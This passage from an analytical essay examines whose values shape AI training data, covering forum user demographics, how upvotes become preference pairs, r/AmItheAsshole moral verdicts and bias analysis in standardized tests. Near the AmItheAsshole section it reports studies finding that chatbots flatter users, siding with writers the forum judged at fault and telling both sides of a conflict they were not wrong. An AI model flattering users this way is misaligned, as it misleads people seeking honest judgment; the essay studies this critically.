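There appears to be no public equivalent of Pew's survey for any of the three, so we have no reliable figure for u and can't repeat the education calculation. The direction of the skew is uncertain too. Zhihu may well have a larger share of graduates and big-city residents than China as a whole, as its reputation suggests. But Tieba attracts fans of games, celebrities and schools, and Zhidao collects short practical questions, many from people who arrive through Baidu's search engine. Even with a good survey of all three, we wouldn't know how much of COIG-P comes from each site.

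Since October 2017, Chinese rules have required forum operators to verify users' real identities before letting them post, which Reddit doesn't do. Users may still appear under a pseudonym, but some may decide not to ask delicate questions about family, health or politics. This affects w rather than u, so even a perfect survey of who visits these sites wouldn't detect it.

### How few people write most of the posts?

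In 2006 the web-usability consultant Jakob Nielsen popularized the 90-9-1 rule. He wrote that in most online communities, 90% of users only read, 9% contribute occasionally, and 1% write most of the material. People often treat the rule as a law, so it is worth comparing with measurements.

Van Mierlo (2014), in *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, examined support groups for people dealing with alcohol, depression, panic attacks and smoking. The most active 1% of members wrote about three-quarters of the posts, and the least active 90% wrote under 2%. This is very close to the 1% rule, which holds that 1% of members write most of the content and 90% only read. Wojcik and Hughes (2019), in *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, found a flatter pattern among American adults on Twitter. The most active 10% wrote 80% of the tweets, and the other 90% wrote the remaining fifth, much more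 than the rule predicts.

A small minority writes most of the material, but the exact percentages vary by site and depend on who counts as a user. Suppose, for illustration, that five million people post on Reddit on a given day. They would be 10% of the 50.7 million logged-in daily users, 4% of all daily users, and 1% of the 471.6 million people who visit in a week, so the same number of posters could support a 90-10 rule or a 99-1 rule. Zhihu's prospectus reported that 43.1 million people had contributed content by the end of 2020. That total includes people who had since left the site, so although it equals more than half the number of monthly users, it doesn't mean that more than half of them contributed.

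For a dataset, concentration reduces the number of people whose views are present. Take a forum with 100,000 members where the top 1% write 75% of the posts, the next 9% write 23% and the rest write 2%. If members within each band post equally often, the chance that two randomly chosen posts have the same author is

0.75² / 1,000 + 0.23² / 9,000 + 0.02² / 90,000 ≈ 0.00057

On a forum where everyone posted equally, that chance would be one divided by the number of members. Since 1 / 0.00057 is about 1,760, a sample of posts from this forum has roughly the variety of authors we'd expect from a forum of 1,760 equally active people. Collecting more posts from it mostly adds posts by the same thousand members.

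On question-and-answer sites, many people ask once and leave, while a small core of regulars writes answers for years, so questions probably come from a wider group than answers do. COIG-P uses only the questions, so it avoids the worst of this concentration. A dataset that uses forum answers as the preferred and rejected texts reflects the regulars' style and opinions, in proportion to how much each of them writes. A developer could limit this by capping the number of posts from each author, if the data still includes usernames.

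The dataset's selection rules can then narrow the group again. Reddit has more than 100,000 active communities, each with its own members and moderators, and developers train models on a selection of them rather than an average. A developer who takes family questions from a personal finance community will find people who treat moving out as a matter of rent and savings. A question about moving out would get very different answers in a community for people who have cut off contact with their parents, even if both communities had the same mix of ages and education levels.

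### Why demographics don't settle values

Suppose that 60% of American graduates and 50% of other adults would advise the 26-year-old to move out. Graduates make up 34% of all adults, so overall support for moving out would be 53.4%. Raising the share of graduates to 50%, as on Reddit, would increase support to 55%. The large imbalance in education shifts the result by only 1.6 points because opinions differ much less between the two groups than within them. Zhang and colleagues also found that people disagreed within each country they surveyed.

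Now suppose that the people who join Reddit are more independent-minded than others with the same education, so that 75% of the graduates there and 65% of the rest favor moving out. Support on the forum is then 70%. Most of the gap from the national figure comes from which members of each group chose to join, and you couldn't see that in a table of users' age, sex and education. Giving graduates less weight would lower support only to 68.4%.

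The size of this second effect in practice is an open question, and the clearest comparisons concern Twitter and Facebook rather than forums. In *Twitter and Facebook Are Not Representative of the General Population*, Mellon and Prosser (2017) compared users of the two sites with non-users in a random sample of British adults. The users were younger, better educated and more liberal, and they paid more attention to politics. Among people of the same age, sex and education, however, the researchers found no statistically significant differences between users and non-users in political values or behaviour. If that held everywhere, developers could correct for most of the difference between a site's users and the public by reweighting by demographics.

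American evidence is less encouraging. Pew found in 2019 that Democrats on Twitter were more likely than other Democrats to call themselves liberal, and less interested in compromise. But this comparison doesn't control for age or education, so it doesn't directly contradict the British result. Twitter's Democrats may be more liberal partly because they are younger. The British survey found no statistically significant differences, but it could have missed modest ones.

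Of the figures for Reddit, party affiliation comes closest to measuring values. Pew Research Center found that 63% of Reddit's regular news readers in the United States were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 34% were Republicans or leaned Republican. This gives a reasonable first guess about how these readers would divide over abortion or gun control. It is a much worse guide to what they think grown children owe their parents, since many Republicans and Democrats agree with each other on that question and disagree with their own families.

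The gap between a site's users and the public also changes with the subject. Wojcik and Hughes asked Twitter users and American adults in general the same questions. The Twitter users were more likely to think that immigrants strengthen the country and that Black people and women are treated unfairly, but on several other subjects the two groups gave similar answers. A forum's users could therefore represent the public well on some questions and poorly on others. To find out which, someone would have to ask both the users and a representative sample of the public the questions in the dataset.

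## What does an upvote record?

Forum readers vote on what others write. Reddit and Stack Exchange display *net votes*, meaning upvotes minus downvotes, and a developer can label the answer with more net votes as the better one. This yields millions of free labels from people who weren't following a company's instructions. But voters don't choose between two answers. A reader can upvote both, or read only the first and leave. The developer creates the comparison afterwards by applying a rule, and different rules produce different labels from the same votes.

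### Turning votes into pairs

Askell and colleagues used one rule for Stack Exchange and another for Reddit. They gave each Stack Exchange answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with negative votes scored −1. The researchers then drew two answers with different scores and labelled the higher one as better. The asker's acceptance adds one point, which would otherwise take roughly a doubling of votes, so it counts for about as much as everyone else's votes combined. An accepted answer with 6 upvotes scores 4 and beats an unaccepted one with 10, which scores 3. Without the acceptance, the two would tie and could not be paired.

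On Reddit they drew two comments from the same point in a thread and labelled the one with more upvotes as better, whenever each had appeared. They used only 50 subreddits, Reddit's topic communities, which they believed had the best data:

| Subject | Approved subreddits |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | explainlikeimfive, todayilearned, science, askscience, history, AskHistorians, philosophy, space, YouShouldKnow, Foodforthought, Documentaries, podcasts |
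| Advice and self-improvement | relationship_advice, socialskills, personalfinance, LifeProTips, lifehacks, IWantToLearn, GetMotivated, EatCheapAndHealthy, Fitness, bodyweightfitness, SkincareAddiction, malefashionadvice, femalefashionadvice |
| Technology and hobbies | buildapc, programming, technology, gadgets, DIY, gardening, travel, sports, boardgames, Games, gaming |
| Books and fiction | books, suggestmeabook, scifi, Fantasy, WritingPrompts |
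| Stories, debate and entertainment | tifu, changemyview, IAmA, bestof, Showerthoughts, mildlyinteresting, Damnthatsinteresting, UpliftingNews, ifyoulikeblank |

None of the 50 is mainly about politics, religion or raising children.

The researchers call this first round of training on pairs *preference model pre-training*. Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million pairs, Wikipedia edits 1.4 million and Reddit 1.1 million. After this stage, models with more than about a billion parameters needed fewer examples to learn new tasks, including judging summaries and answering moral questions.

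The exact ranking of answers transferred less well. When the researchers replaced each ranked pair with two separate labels, good for one text and bad for the other, accuracy on new tasks was about 5 percentage points higher after 500 training pairs and 2 points higher after 5,000. They suspect that a model that has learned one ranking in detail must partly unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently.

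The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), built from Reddit, includes a pair of comments only if the one with the higher score was posted later. Early comments have longer to collect votes, so a high score may only reflect a head start. One line of SHP's documentation reverses this order, but the data fields follow the later-comment rule. Researchers still use SHP, for instance in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) and in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), which also uses Stack Exchange votes.

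SHP holds 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits. The subreddits were chosen for having readers who value helpfulness and questions whose answers have some objective basis, rather than ones based entirely on personal experience. Questions about engineering, cooking and baking make up 42% of the pairs. To be included, a post needs a score of at least 10 and each comment at least 2, where a score is net votes plus one.

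Suppose the 26-year-old asks whether to leave home, and five comments follow:

| Comment | Time after the post | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Move out now, you'll never feel ready | 10 minutes | 310 |
| B. Stay a year, save, and agree a date with your parents | 50 minutes | 95 |
| C. But who will fix your parents' printer? | 2 hours | 180 |
| D. In my family nobody leaves before marriage, and we're happy | 6 hours | 12 |
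| E. I left at 26, and here's my budget | 9 hours | 40 |

Five comments make ten possible pairs. Under the Reddit rule of Askell and colleagues, any of the ten could enter the dataset, and A would win every pair it was in. SHP's rule keeps only the two pairs in which a later comment outscored an earlier one, C over B and E over D. It leaves out A, the most popular comment, because A came first and nobody can tell how much of its lead it owes to that. Leaving out labels that might be wrong seems sensible, but in one of the two remaining pairs, the higher-scoring comment is a joke and the other gives advice.

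Both rules also discard the size of the gap between the two scores. *VPO* (2024) describes converting the scores into a probability of preference instead. If we simply take each score as a share of the pair's total, E is preferred to D with a probability of 77% and C to B with 65%. This keeps more information, but the probability still isn't the share of readers who would pick one comment over the other.

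### Votes that follow other votes

The time rule can't correct for the influence of early votes on later ones. A comment with a high score might keep gaining upvotes because the score attracts them or because the comment is good, and ordinary voting records can't separate the two explanations. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) separated them with an experiment on a news site that worked much like Reddit. Over five months, the experiment randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive one fake upvote, one fake downvote or no fake vote.

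According to MIT News, the fake upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised the final rating by 25% on average. The fake downvote attracted more downvotes, but other readers also corrected it with upvotes, and the two effects cancelled out. Herding appeared in comments on politics, culture and society, and business, but not in those on economics, IT or general news. If the same holds on forums, early votes may distort labels most on subjects where people's values differ.

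The fake votes might have changed who voted or how the same people voted. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) explains that the researchers followed individual users over time to check. They found little sign that the upvotes attracted unusually positive voters, and good evidence that the same kinds of people voted more favourably. So at least part of a comment's score can be a response to its earlier score.

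A later experiment on Reddit itself had different results. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, gave random votes to 93,019 posts and, separately, to about 96,000 comments, then recorded the scores four days later:

| Fake vote | Final score of posts | Final score of comments |
|---|---|---|
| One upvote | 11% higher | No significant change in the average |
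| One downvote | 5% lower | 37% lower |

The site in the 2013 experiment listed comments by recency, so a fake vote changed the score readers saw but not the comment's position. On Reddit, a vote changes both. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, and Glenski and Weninger think one early downvote may be enough to hide a comment in a busy thread. Their null result for upvoted comments is less firm than it appears in the table, because a few huge scores dominate the averages and rank-based tests did find a difference.

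The results for comments matter most for preference data because developers compare comments. An unlucky early downvote could push comment D, the one about marriage, down the rankings before anyone who agrees with it arrives. If its score fell below 2, SHP would drop it, and the dataset would not contain that view, even as the losing side of a pair.

Most of these effects are too small to overturn a large gap in scores. If an earlier comment scores 44 and a later one would have scored 40, SHP records no preference, but a 25% boost lifts the later comment to 50, and SHP then records it as preferred. Such a boost is much less likely to decide the result when one comment has twice the other's score, and Stanford suggests training only on pairs with a ratio of two or more. It reports that on cooking questions this smaller set gave more accurate models. In the invented thread, that rule would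 remove the joke's win, since 180 is less than twice 95, and keep only the budget's win over the family custom.

Votes also affect who keeps writing. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (*Good Question!*, 2026) randomly upvoted new questions on Stack Overflow in 2022 and followed 22,856 users. Within four weeks, 18.4% of those who got an upvote had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of the rest. This was partly because upvoted questions became more visible and so more likely to get an answer. A community that upvotes a certain kind of post will therefore tend to retain the people who write it, and later datasets will contain more of their answers.

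### What communities reward

Voters on different subreddits reward different things. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict net votes from traits such as politeness, humor and empathy, and tested it on 45 subreddits. Length counted for more on AskHistorians, sarcasm on MaliciousCompliance (a forum for stories about obeying bad orders to the letter), and empathy in support groups. A label from one of these forums means something like "better by the standards of this forum". Stanford reports that, as a result, a model trained on votes about cooking predicts votes about cars poorly.

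Some of those standards are written rules that moderators enforce. AskHistorians expects answers with citations, and its moderators remove many that fall short. Voters choose among the answers that remain, so their votes reflect the moderators' standards as well as their own. Most of SHP's subreddits don't require citations, and Stanford warns that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one.

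Votes also depend on circumstances unrelated to the text, such as the time of day. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much these circumstances matter on WritingPrompts, where users post short stories. Their model predicted which stories did well with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Correcting for about 70 irrelevant features lowered the score towards 0.73, so roughly a fifth of the model's improvement over guessing probably had nothing to do with the quality of the stories.

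The same research also supports using votes. Spangher and colleagues had language models write criteria that might explain people's choices, then compared the criteria's predictions with those of a model trained directly on texts and votes. The criteria captured only 57% of the predictable preference for crowd-rated stories, compared with about 85% for votes on jokes. A developer who replaces votes with written instructions for an AI judge could therefore lose much of what readers like about a story, even if the instructions are excellent.

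### What a model learns from upvotes alone

In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested upvotes as the only training signal for a small preference model. They trained it on answers to 905,000 Stack Exchange questions, always treating the answer with more upvotes as better. The model scored some irrelevant answers, written for related but different questions, higher than ChatGPT answers that drew on relevant evidence.

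The votes were somewhat informative, since human raters preferred the most upvoted answer to the worst human answer to the same question in 79% of 134 pairs. But people on Stack Exchange rarely answer a completely different question from the one asked, so the training pairs contained almost no off-topic answers, and none in the style of a chatbot. The data therefore barely recorded a preference for relevance, though the voters surely cared about it.

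Rosset and colleagues added training pairs built by rule. For each question, they:

- ranked the site's own answers above popular answers to related questions, to teach relevance;
- ranked a ChatGPT answer written with search results above one written without them;
- ranked a sound answer above a copy in which ChatGPT had corrupted the facts;
- ranked an answer based on relevant passages above one based on irrelevant passages;
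- had ChatGPT merge the two most upvoted answers, and ranked the result above the remaining ones.

Human raters checked the constructed pairs, and any type whose intended winner they chose less than 70% of the time was dropped. On 500 hard research questions, the version of the model trained only on upvotes agreed with the human majority 38% of the time, worse than chance. Adding the relevance rule alone lowered this to 34%, adding the rule about search results raised it to 57%, and the full set reached 67%, slightly above GPT-4's 65%.

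A score below 50% means that what the upvote model had learned led it to prefer the worse answer more often than the better one on this test. Language models wrote all the answers, so the upvote model may have scored the better ones lower because they didn't sound like a regular Stack Exchange user. Style also makes the improvement harder to interpret. Most of the added rules use answers that ChatGPT wrote, so the final model may partly have learned to favor a chatbot's style, a risk the researchers acknowledge. Still, the relevance rule uses only human answers, and it roughly doubled the model's score for picking out the most upvoted answer among off-topic ones.

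### Moral verdicts

A vote on most subreddits might mean "useful", "funny" or "I agree", but on r/AmItheAsshole it is closer to a moral judgment. Users describe a conflict from their own lives, and commenters judge whether the writer, the other person, everyone or no one is at fault. After 18 hours a program labels the post with the verdict of the top-scoring comment, which can differ from the overall opinion. If three comments that clear the writer score 200, 150 and 100, and one that blames them scores 260, the program labels the writer at fault, even though the comments in their favor total 450 points.

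Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took long scenarios from r/AmItheAsshole for ETHICS, a collection of moral tests published in 2021, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. This filter makes the labels reliable records of the forum's opinion, but it removes most of the hard cases. Askell and colleagues trained on the part of ETHICS that contains these posts, so they left r/AmItheAsshole off their list of approved subreddits to avoid overlap. Its absence therefore doesn't show that they distrusted its verdicts.

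Scruples, a dataset by Nicholas Lourie and colleagues, preserves the disagreement among the forum's commenters. It pairs 32,000 of the forum's stories with 625,000 judgments from the comments, and a model has to predict how opinion divides as well as which side wins. In a separate part of Scruples, paid workers compare two actions taken from the posts and choose the less ethical one. Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that gave moral verdicts on everyday situations, was trained on these comparisons and on other collections whose situations came partly from the forum. In most of that material, paid workers judged situations taken from the forum, so Delphi learned more from the forum about what people argue over than about who is right.

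Little is known about who votes there. Stanford notes that demographic information isn't available for individual subreddits, and people who choose to judge strangers' disputes with in-laws and flatmates may not resemble Reddit's users as a whole.

The best argument for these verdicts is that the dilemmas are real, or at least that people took the trouble to write them down, and that hundreds of readers may judge a single one, where InstructGPT mostly relied on one labeler. Li and colleagues add that people who know they are taking part in research may pick the respectable answer over the one they like, which an anonymous voter has less reason to do. On the other side, voters hear only the writer's account, and they can see how others have voted. If ρ is the average correlation between two votes that comes from this influence, n votes are worth about

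n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a modest ρ of 0.05, a thousand votes are worth about 20. That is still more than one labeler, but far fewer than a thousand.

Chatbots often disagree with the forum's verdicts, though their training text almost certainly includes many of its threads. In a 2025 study, Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen gave seven models more than 10,000 of the forum's dilemmas. Each model's verdicts were fairly consistent, but the models often disagreed with one another and differed substantially from the forum. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that eleven models sided with the writer in 51% of cases where the forum had found the writer at fault.

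That gap could mean chatbots flatter their users or the forum is harsh. An earlier study by Cheng's group, from 2025, points to flattery. The researchers presented each side of the same conflicts separately, and in 48% of cases the models told both parties they weren't in the wrong.

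## What do standardized tests assume and teach?

Forum users can argue about a family quarrel for days, and several opposing comments may each win votes. When an exam board writes a question about the same quarrel, it decides the right answer for every candidate before anyone takes the test. Whose views end up in exam questions therefore depends on how test makers write and choose the questions and mark the answers.

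### How a question gets into a test

Test makers usually start from a syllabus, a list of what the questions may cover. The testing center of China's human resources ministry (人力资源和社会保障部人事考试中心) says in *事业单位公开招聘分类考试公共科目笔试考试大纲* (2025) that it worked with experts from several fields on the syllabus for exams used to hire staff at schools, hospitals and other public institutions. A syllabus also shapes teaching. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues point out in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017) that most Chinese provinces tell high schools roughly what the college entrance exam, the *gaokao*, will cover, and that teachers plan their courses accordingly.

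Test makers then write more questions than they need and use trials to choose among them. Lin and Steedle's *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* describes this process at ACT, which makes one of the two main American college admission tests. Reviewers check each question for bias, and then students answer some of the new questions in a short booklet after the real test, which yields about 1,000 responses per question. ACT drops questions that are too easy or too hard, as well as those with low *discrimination*, which here means that students with high total scores barely do better on them than students with low scores.

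This makes the total score more consistent, but it also makes each new test resemble the old ones. Freedle (2006), in *How and Why Standardized Tests Systematically Underestimate African-Americans' True Verbal Ability*, reports Jay Rosner's argument that test makers end up choosing questions on which White students outperform Black students, even though trials also turn up questions with the opposite result. This is statistically plausible. If White students have higher totals on average, a question on which Black students do better will tend to have lower discrimination, because more of its correct answers come from students with lower totals. It is then more likely to fail the trial, even if nobody looks at race. So letting students leave the question about their race blank, as Freedle suggests, probably wouldn't help much.

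The size of this effect is unclear, partly because question-level results by race are hard to get. Undark's *Born of Eugenics, Can Standardized Testing Escape Its Past?* reports that Rosner could find none for the law school admission test when preparing to testify about it.

### One approved answer

Examiners might set an essay on what grown children owe their parents. Candidates could argue for money, company, obedience or nothing at all, and examiners can reward any of these if the argument is good. A multiple-choice question needs an answer that every marker would accept, so its writer might instead ask which duties Chinese law places on adult children. The Civil Code requires them to support parents who can't work or are in financial difficulty, so this question has a correct answer. A candidate can know the law and still think it requires too much or too little, but the answer sheet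 doesn't record that opinion.

Other questions involve a value judgment but are still marked against an answer key. In a sample question from Hubei's 2024 civil-service exam outline, *湖北省2024年度省市县乡考试录用公务员公共科目笔试考试大纲*, candidates imagine running a city where the air contains far too much coarse dust but normal levels of fine particles and harmful gases. They choose among combinations of four measures: cleaning up suburban cement works, cleaning up suburban paper mills, restricting cars in the city, and planting more greenery in the suburbs. The correct combination improves the air most effectively with the least impact. The sources of coarse dust are a matter of fact, but judging "least impact" involves weighing a cement worker's wages against a driver's commute, and people could reasonably weigh these differently.

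An answer key can also rest on an assumption that its writer didn't notice. Freedle describes research by Clifford Hill and Eric Larsen on how African American third-graders understood reading tests. The correct answer to one question depended on a child's "home" being a single house. Many of the children had extended families and used the word for their grandmother's or aunt's house too, so they often chose the wrong answer. Interviews showed that they had understood both the passage and the question.

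### Differential item functioning

Testing companies can't interview every student, so they use statistics to look for questions that are harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Such questions have *differential item functioning* (DIF). Analysts can't observe ability directly, so they usually compare students from each group who have the same total score.

Suppose that two groups of 400 students, R and F, take a test with a question like the one about "home":

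| Total score | Students in R | R's success on the question | Students in F | F's success on the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 100 | 50% | 300 | 40% |
| Higher | 300 | 70% | 100 | 62% |

Overall, 65% of R and 45.5% of F answer correctly, a gap of 19.5 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because F has more low scorers. If F's students had matched the success rate of R's students at each score level, 55% of them would have answered correctly. The remaining 9.5 points are DIF:

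DIF = sum over score levels of w · (F's success − R's success) = 0.75 · (−0.10) + 0.25 · (−0.08) = −0.095

Here w is the share of F's students at each score level. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the SAT, the other main American admission test, uses this calculation to describe DIF. To detect it, ETS uses the Mantel-Haenszel method, which compares the odds of success instead. In this example, the odds of a correct answer are about 1.47 times as high for R's students as for F's students with similar totals. ETS converts that ratio to its own scale:

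−2.35 · ln(1.47) ≈ −0.9

ETS puts questions into three categories, from A (negligible) to C (large), and any absolute value below 1 falls into A. So a gap of nine or ten percentage points can count as negligible. Dorans (2010), in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*, defends this kind of tolerance by pointing out that it takes ten questions with a 10-point gap to change a student's expected score by one question.

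Lin and Steedle examined 10,204 of ACT's trial questions and found about 94% in category A. When diverse panels of experts reviewed the rest, they could almost never find a reason for the difference. Some of the flagged maths questions contained only numbers and symbols. Many flags are probably false alarms, since simulated tests with no DIF also produced some. The analysis may also miss real problems. To get enough responses, ACT compares White students with a single group of Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American students, so a question that is harder for Black students and easier for Asian students might not be flagged.

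DIF doesn't always make a question unfair. Burton and Burton give the example of science questions that require some maths. These can be harder for women and some minority students, who on average take fewer advanced maths courses, but test makers may keep them because the test is meant to cover that maths. In *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, Ackerman and Ma (2025) explain that DIF arises because questions draw on different mixtures of abilities and the groups differ in those abilities.

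The comparison also misses unfairness that all the questions share equally, because the total score comes from those same questions. If every question were equally unfair to F, F's totals would fall too, and students with the same total would still do about equally well on each question. DIF analysis finds questions that function differently from the rest of a test, so it can't show that the test as a whole is fair.

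### The dispute over the SAT

Freedle (2003), in *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias*, claimed that among students with the same total SAT score, Black students did worse than White students on easy verbal questions and better on hard ones. He suggested that easy questions use common words whose meanings differ between communities, while hard questions use rare words that students of all backgrounds have to learn.

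Freedle's examples come from SATs of the 1980s. An easy question required students to see that bark is to a tree as skin is to a fruit, and a hard one that a sycophant is to flattery as a swindler is to fraudulence. He later acknowledged that no study had compared the meanings each group gives to common words, so his explanation was hard to verify.

He proposed giving minority students an additional score based on the harder half of the verbal questions. He estimated that this would raise some students' scores by 200 to 300 points on a scale from 200 to 800 and cut the average gap between Black and White students by a third.

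Researchers at ETS objected to Freedle's arithmetic. He had calculated success rates only among students who attempted a question, leaving out those who skipped it or ran out of time. Suppose 100 students take a test. All of them answer an early question and 80 get it right, but only 50 reach a late question and 40 get it right. Freedle's method gives a success rate of 80% for both questions, though only 40% of all the students got the late one right. Dorans reports that correcting this greatly reduced the advantage of the new score. *Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution* (Dorans and Zeller, 2004) also reanalyzes the old tests and gets DIF results inconsistent with his. It calls his data dated, since ETS began screening SAT questions for DIF only in the late 1980s.

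The College Board, which owns the SAT, and the statistician Howard Wainer argued that guessing could produce Freedle's pattern without any cultural difference in vocabulary. When a question is so hard that most students guess, success rates in different groups move closer together.

The pattern was already known. Kulick and Hu (1989), in *Examining the Relationship Between Differential Item Functioning and Item Difficulty*, had found a general relationship between DIF and difficulty in nine administrations of the SAT, and Dorans writes that he never disputed it.

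In *Unfair Treatment?* (2010), Santelices and Wilson tested Freedle's claim on newer SAT questions from 1994 and 1999, using data on Californian students whose best language was English. They confirmed the pattern for Black students on the verbal test. According to Inside Higher Ed, they found no such pattern for Latino students or in maths. Inside Higher Ed also reports the College Board's objection that a Californian sample was too narrow.

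The strength of the pattern was less certain. Santelices and Wilson measured it by the correlation between each question's DIF and the share of all students who answered it correctly. A negative correlation means that Black students did relatively better on harder questions. The strongest correlation was −0.41, but Dorans noticed that it was only −0.14 in another sample of students, who took the same 1999 questions with the sections in a different order. Each sample included fewer than 1,000 Black students. In the nationwide data for that test, with 28,753 Black and 227,931 White students, he found a correlation of −0.18.

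However, Dorans measured difficulty among Black students only, so his figure isn't directly comparable. Measuring it among all students, as Santelices and Wilson did, gives a correlation of −0.29 in the same nationwide data. For the 1994 test, Dorans reports a correlation of −0.02, again using difficulty among Black students. The pattern therefore seems real but weaker than in the Californian data, and it may not appear in every test.

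The differences on individual questions were also small. On the 1999 test, DIF ranged from 9 percentage points against Black students to 6 points in their favor. Of 468 verbal questions used that year, ETS placed 452 in category A and only one in category C, a question on which Black students did better than matched White students.

Santelices and Wilson (2015) then tested Freedle's remedy, with some of the corrections ETS had asked for, in *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits*. The new score raised Black students' verbal average from 382 to 407, compared with a White average of 502, which would close about a fifth of the gap. Part of the rise may come from the method, which predicts full scores from half the test and so pulls low scores up towards the White average. Using the new score instead of the ordinary one did not significantly improve minority students' chances of admission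 or predictions of how they would do at college.

By then the two sides agreed that DIF could be related to difficulty, but they disagreed about why and about whether it was unfair. Ordinary SAT scores tend to predict higher college grades for Black students than they earn. This is hard to reconcile with Freedle's view that the scores underestimate Black students, unless something about college also holds them back. More recent evidence from ACT is mixed. Lin and Steedle found no clear relationship between difficulty and DIF by race in English, maths or reading, but they did find one in science.

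### Comparing tests across languages

These disputes concern students who took the same test in the same language. Translating a test can also change how hard a question is. "Sycophant" is a rare word in English, but a Chinese translator might accurately render it as *mapijing*, an everyday insult, which would make Freedle's hard question easy.

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, has elaborate checks for translation problems. The organizers provide the questions in English and French. Two translators work independently, preferably one from the English version and one from the French, and a third person combines their translations. Independent verifiers then compare the result with the source. Countries also try out the questions on students before the main test, which can reveal problems in translations that had seemed fine.

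After the test, PISA's analysts check whether each question has roughly the same difficulty in every country, relative to the other questions. Since 2015, when a question is unusually hard or easy in one country, they have been able to give it a separate difficulty value there instead of discarding it. This describes that country's answers more accurately, but leaves fewer questions with the same difficulty value in every country.

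In 2009, Aletta Grisay and colleagues compared question difficulties across national versions of PISA's reading test. Versions in Western languages were fairly consistent with one another, but those from East Asia and the Middle East differed more. The Danish statistician Svend Kreiner argued that such differences made PISA's reading rankings unreliable. He calculated that Japan could have placed anywhere from 8th to 40th in 2006, depending on which questions counted. The OECD objected that he got this spread by selecting small groups of questions. Averaging over many questions cancels out some of the differences, but only if they don't mostly favor the same countries.

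The blind spot in DIF analysis also matters more here, because a translation could make every question slightly harder, lowering students' totals without making any single question stand out. Testing bilingual students in both languages could help separate the effect of translation from differences in what countries teach, but bilingual students may not be typical of either country.

### Can a curriculum change political attitudes?

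Tests can reward particular values, and teachers may pass those values on while preparing students for the exam. The best evidence on whether students adopt them comes from China, which introduced new high school politics textbooks province by province. Shandong, Ningxia, Hainan and Guangdong began in 2004, and by 2010 every province except Shanghai had made the change. Only students starting high school used the new books, so students in the same province who started a year apart could study different ones.

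Government documents set out the attitudes the new curriculum was supposed to encourage, and Cantoni and colleagues checked whether it had. In 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. Their statistical model can be written in words:

attitude = effect of starting year + effect of province + β · (new curriculum) + individual variation

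The new-curriculum term is 1 for students who used the new books and 0 for the rest, and β is the effect of the curriculum. If trust in officials rises from one year's students to the next in a province that has just changed its books, but not in provinces that haven't, β measures the difference. Fixed differences between provinces and nationwide changes over time cancel out.

| Area | Difference under the new curriculum |
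|---|---|
| Governance | More trust in officials, and a belief that bribery is less common and less effective |
| Political institutions | A higher rating of China as a democracy, but more doubt about unrestricted democracy |
| Economic institutions | More doubt about free markets |
| Chinese identity | No statistically significant difference |
| Environment | No statistically significant difference, though answers leaned against the government's aims |
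| Behavior | Less investment in stocks and bonds, but no significant difference in political activity or cooperation with ethnic minorities |

In the first three areas, attitudes shifted by about 10 to 20% of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the middle of the distribution to between the 54th and 58th percentile. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated a *persuasion rate*, the share of students who accept a view because of the curriculum among those who would otherwise have rejected it. If 50 of every 100 students would hold a view anyway and the curriculum raises this to 54, it has persuaded 4 of the other 50, a rate of 8%. The median rate across the survey questions was also 8%. Earlier research had estimated 3 to 8% for Fox News.

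Because students might repeat answers they had learned for exams, the researchers took most of their questions from existing social surveys and avoided exam-style wording. Students gave a wide range of answers, and trust in banks, foreign investors and other non-governmental groups didn't change. About 94% also picked the textbook cover that their province and starting year predicted.

The sample is a bigger concern. Only 18.6% of Peking University's undergraduates responded, and the university admits some of the best students in China, who may absorb a curriculum more thoroughly than others or be more critical of it. A follow-up survey of 347 students who had not answered the first one gave similar results on governance and markets, but quite different results on whether ordinary people can choose good leaders. The findings about democracy are therefore less secure than those about trust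 in officials.

The study measures the combined effect of textbooks, lessons and exam preparation over three years. It can't isolate the effect of exam questions because the gaokao syllabus changed along with the textbooks. Exam pressure doesn't seem to have been the main cause, since most of the effects were similar for science and humanities students, even though the politics test mattered much less for science students' university admission. The study doesn't show what exam questions would do without the lessons, let alone what they do in a model's training set.

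### What China's exams ask

The Administrative Aptitude Test, the civil-service exam that supplied some of COIG-P's prompts, has become more openly political. The outline for the 2015 national exam, *中央机关及其直属机构2015年度考试录用公务员公共科目考试大纲*, lists five sections, with no separate section on political theory. Hubei's 2024 outline lists the same five. By 2025, Chongqing had added political theory as a sixth section, according to *重庆市2025年度公开考试录用公务员公共科目考试大纲*. Anhui had added it too, and its outline, *安徽省2025年度考试录用公务员笔试考试大纲*, gives candidates 120 minutes for 125 questions.

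| Section | What candidates do | Where values can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Political theory | Identify the Communist Party's ideas and current policies | The key follows the official position |
| Common knowledge | Answer questions on politics, economics, culture and science | Depends on the subject |
| Language | Find a passage's main point, fill gaps and identify the writer's attitude | Mostly through the choice of passages |
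| Quantity | Solve arithmetic and word problems | Rarely |
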